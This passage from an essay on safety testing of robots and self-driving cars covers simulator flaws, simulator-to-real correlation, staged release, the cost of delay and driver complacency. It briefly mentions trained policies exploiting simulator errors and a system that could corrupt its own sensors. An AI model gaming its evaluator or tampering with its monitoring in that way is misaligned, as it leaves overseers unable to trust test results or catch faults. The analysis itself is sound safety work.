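The frozen events in STEVO-Bench suggest how an untested simulator could teach a robot something harmful. A robot filling a bath could follow a policy of watching the water and turning off the tap in time, or it could leave to do something else and come back too late to prevent a flood. In a simulator where events stop when the camera turns away, the water stops rising as soon as the robot leaves. The second policy would then never cause a flood and would get more done, so it would score higher and training would favour it. A perturbation test of the simulator,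 with the same running tap in view and out of view, would expose the fault before any policy had learned to depend on it.

Developers check such simulators by comparing simulated success rates with real ones. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, the simulator ranks two randomly chosen policies correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi},$$

which is 66% for the original correlation of 0.47 in *Learning What Actions Change* and 79% for the improved one of 0.79. The improvement is useful, but even the better simulator would pick the wrong policy about one time in five.

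A correlation is also hard to estimate precisely from a few policies. If a developer measured a correlation of 0.79 with only ten policies, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.32 to 0.95. Narrowing the interval requires testing more policies in real trials, which the simulator was meant to avoid.

Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a policy is safe to release, because a simulator that overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points would still rank all the policies correctly. A correlation measured on policies trained elsewhere also may not hold for a policy trained inside the simulator. That policy may have learned to exploit the simulator's errors, which is how Ha and Schmidhuber's agents failed.

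So developers need to test the simulator before they use it to test anything else, and to repeat some real trials after each round of training. Yang allows for this by using real outcomes to correct both the world model and the agent, but the correction covers only the conditions in those trials.

### The argument for releasing in stages

Releasing a system exposes it to conditions that testers didn't think of. Waymo's confirmation requests caused a serious backlog only when a large fleet encountered thousands of dark traffic signals, and a team working through a list of sensor faults would probably not have included that combination. On this view, it is sensible to start with a few vehicles in easy conditions, watch them closely and then expand.

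The flood incident shows this approach at its best. The car was empty, and the company owned every vehicle affected. The company restricted the whole fleet the same day and decided on a recall within four days.

Those circumstances don't always hold. NHTSA estimated that its original FSD investigation covered 2.4 million Teslas, and Digital Trends gives 3.2 million for the current one. Customers drive these cars wherever they like. A company can learn from release only if it notices failures and can work out what caused them. Tesla reported the fatal crash of November 2023 about seven months after it happened, and NHTSA said gaps in Tesla's data and labelling may also have led to under-reporting.

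That can be hard even after a serious crash. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and hit a patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed this, and the police had not released the car's software version. Until investigators have the car's logs, they can't tell whether the software failed.

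A small first stage will also miss rare conditions. Suppose one car would meet a condition once in every 10,000 days of driving, on average. A trial of 100 cars for 30 days would have about a 26% chance of meeting it, while a fleet of 3,791 cars would meet it about every two and a half days. A backlog like the one in San Francisco might not appear in the trial, because 100 cars may never send enough requests to cause one.

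### The cost of waiting

Delay can also do harm. If a new system is safer than what it replaces, people get hurt while they wait for it. Let $T$ be the number of months that testing would take and $b$ the number of injuries that the system would prevent each month. Let $q$ be the chance that it has a serious hidden fault, $c$ the chance that the tests would find that fault, and $L$ the number of injuries it would cause before anyone found and fixed it in use. Leaving aside the cost of the tests themselves, testing first prevents more injuries than it costs if

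$$q\,c\,L > b\,T.$$

Suppose the system would prevent 2 injuries a month and the tests take 3 months, so 6 people are injured because of the delay. If there is a 10% chance of a fault that would injure 200 people, tests that find it half the time prevent 10 injuries on average and are worth the wait. If the tests find it only 20% of the time, they prevent 4 injuries on average, which is fewer than the delay causes.

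The argument against delay therefore requires good evidence that $b$ is positive. Waymo claims to have improved road safety over more than 100 million miles, but a company with a new system has no such record and would have to rely on tests to predict whether its system will improve safety. The argument also requires $L$ to be small. Starting with a few cars reduces $L$, provided that failures are visible and someone can stop the cars quickly. Watching a system in use might never reveal the fault if the system could corrupt its own sensors, as in the vault.

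Testing before release works only if people think of the condition, agree on what should happen, and reproduce it closely enough for the result to hold on the road. Fog, glare and road works are easy to think of, so it is hard to defend leaving them for customers to discover. Someone also has to be willing to postpone the release if the system fails. In the plan-selection example, a test that identified nine of the ten bad plans would cut the planner's failure rate from two thirds to one sixth, but only if the planner then discarded those nine.

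Digital Trends notes that US regulation relies largely on monitoring vehicles in use and requiring recalls, so some risks become visible only on the road. In July 2026, China published a mandatory standard for more highly automated cars, which calls for confirmatory tests by outside organisations. It takes effect in July 2027, so its results can't yet be compared with those of the American approach.

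### When a good result makes people careless

Passing a test can make a system more dangerous if people then supervise it less. Suppose FSD needs a driver to step in 25 times per 100,000 miles, and drivers miss 2% of those moments, or 0.5 per 100,000 miles. An update then reduces the need to once per 100,000 miles. If drivers now pay so little attention that they miss half of those moments, the rate of missed interventions is still 0.5.

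These numbers are invented, but the situation is plausible. Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in its critical-intervention measure for version 15 of FSD but has not published the absolute figures, according to UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15*, which relays a report by the news site Electrek. The same version monitors drivers' attention less strictly in its faster driving modes. The intervention measure alone doesn't show whether driving with version 15 is safer, because that depends on how much less attentive drivers become.

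Tesla's public statements may also affect how closely people supervise FSD. In its letter, NHTSA lists posts by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including one in which Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", and asks whether each post implies that the system is more capable than it is.

This objection applies most to how companies report and use test results. A result such as "detects stopped cars at 150 m in clear air and 40 m in fog" gives a supervisor a reason to pay more attention in fog, which a single improvement factor does not. But careful reporting won't help if the driver has stopped looking at the road. A company that wants to relax supervision after a good test should therefore also measure how quickly drivers take over under the new rules.
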